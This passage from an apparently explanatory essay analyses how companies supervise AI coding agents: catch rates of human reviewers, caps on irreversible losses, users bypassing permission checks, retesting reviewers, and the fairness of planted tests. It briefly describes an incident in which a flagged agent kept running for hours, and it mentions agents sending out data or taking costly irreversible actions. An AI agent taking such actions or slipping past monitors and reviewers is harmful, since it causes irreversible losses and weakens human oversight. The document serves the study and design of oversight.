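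But a supervisor who catches half of what the check misses still lets the other half through, so the company still needs to limit how much a dangerous action can cost. If it accepts an expected loss of $1,000 over the 10,000 actions, that limit is about $9,100 with the check alone. Adding the average tester raises it to $9,600, and adding the expert instead raises it to $18,200. A supervisor with a catch rate of h raises the limit by a factor of 1/(1 − h), so catching 50% doubles it and catching 90% makes it ten times as high.

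By this rule, a supervisor would need a 99% catch rate to justify raising a limit from $1,000 to $100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that someone catches at least 99% takes 299 catches in a row. The doubled limit also assumes that the expert's true catch rate is 50%. If the expert made 10 catches out of 20, the lower end of the interval supports a limit of only about $13,000.

Irreversible harm can also happen before an expert responds. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. A quicker decision might have helped, but even an expert can't take back data that an agent has already sent out.

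Wider access could still be worth the risk. In this example, removing the $1,000 cap adds about 55 cents of expected loss per action with the expert and about $1.03 with the average tester. If wider access were worth a dollar per action, the company would gain by allowing it with the expert but not with the average tester. Before allowing it, the company should check whether temporary access to one system, with separate backups, would provide most of the benefit at much less risk.

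On balance, a supervisor's high catch rate is a good reason to allow more autonomy and somewhat looser containment, but not to remove the limits on severe, irreversible harm. Companies can't avoid some irreversible actions, such as paying suppliers and sending emails, but they can cap each payment or delay each message. Where no such limit is possible, a proven expert is better than an unproven one, and a second approver may help. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that two designated supervisors would each leave the responsibility to the other.

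### When people switch safeguards off

Containment protects users only if they leave it on. In Anthropic's figures from June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The figures don't show how many of those sessions ran in a sandbox, where bypassing the checks is less dangerous. The share may also have changed since Anthropic made auto mode the default.

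People who switch safeguards off often have understandable reasons. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Sandboxes also take work because someone has to configure each new capability.

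Safeguards that are too strict can therefore make an agent more dangerous. Suppose the check and the $1,000 cap together reduce the expected loss to $110, but people switch both off for a quarter of the agent's work. The average loss is then about $25,000, more than twice the $11,000 expected if people always used the check alone. Using both safeguards becomes worse than using only the check once people bypass them for about 11% of the work.

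This happens only if one switch removes both safeguards. If people could remove the cap but not the check, the expected loss would never exceed $11,000. A company should therefore prevent users from removing its most important limits, for example by giving the agent an account that can't delete backups. It should also offer a quick way to request temporary access. If many people bypass a limit, the company should find out what work the limit is blocking before punishing anyone.

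### Retesting

A catch rate describes how a supervisor performs in particular conditions. It depends partly on what the prompt shows, as it did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, so a company that redesigns its supervisors' prompts should measure their catch rates again.

Supervisors should also be retested after the automated check changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that an updated monitor can look the same to its users while changing which cases reach them. A supervisor who was good at catching what the old check missed may be worse at catching what the new one misses.

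People who return after months away should take an announced test before getting their former autonomy back, because they may be out of practice or unfamiliar with a new version of the agent. The company should also compare each person's results from early and late in a session to see whether they need shorter sessions.

Between tests, a company can look for signs that a supervisor's attention is slipping. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either could also mean that the supervisor has become more skilled, so these signs are better used to trigger a test than to reduce autonomy directly.

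When results fall, the same paper recommends a break, a change of task or retraining. The company should tighten containment in the meantime, since it may take months to find out whether the remedy has worked. It should also replace its tests regularly and keep them confidential. Ghanem warns that an adversary who learns the tests could optimise against them, and colleagues may describe them to each other.

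### Fairness and privacy

Planted tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that employers could reuse the results in performance evaluations. It also raises Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score.

A company could reduce these problems by telling staff that it plants tests, using individual results only to set permissions, and deleting them after a fixed period. It should let people see and challenge their results, especially if they think a test had no clear right answer. But if the most interesting projects require an agent with wide access, a low score will still affect someone's career, even if their manager never sees the score.

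Comparisons between people can also be unfair. Someone who answers 200 prompts a day may have a lower catch rate than an equally skilled colleague who answers 20, and someone who supervises an unfamiliar system faces harder tests. The company should compare people on similar tests under similar workloads, and reduce a person's workload before concluding that they are the cause of a low catch rate.

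Many companies could set common limits for a team of supervisors instead of scoring each one. If 50 supervisors each take four anonymous tests and catch 60 of the 200 between them, the team's average catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. That is precise enough to set the limits, and at one test a week the testing takes about a month. The average doesn't identify the best supervisors, so those who want more autonomy or wider access than the common limits allow would still need individual tests.
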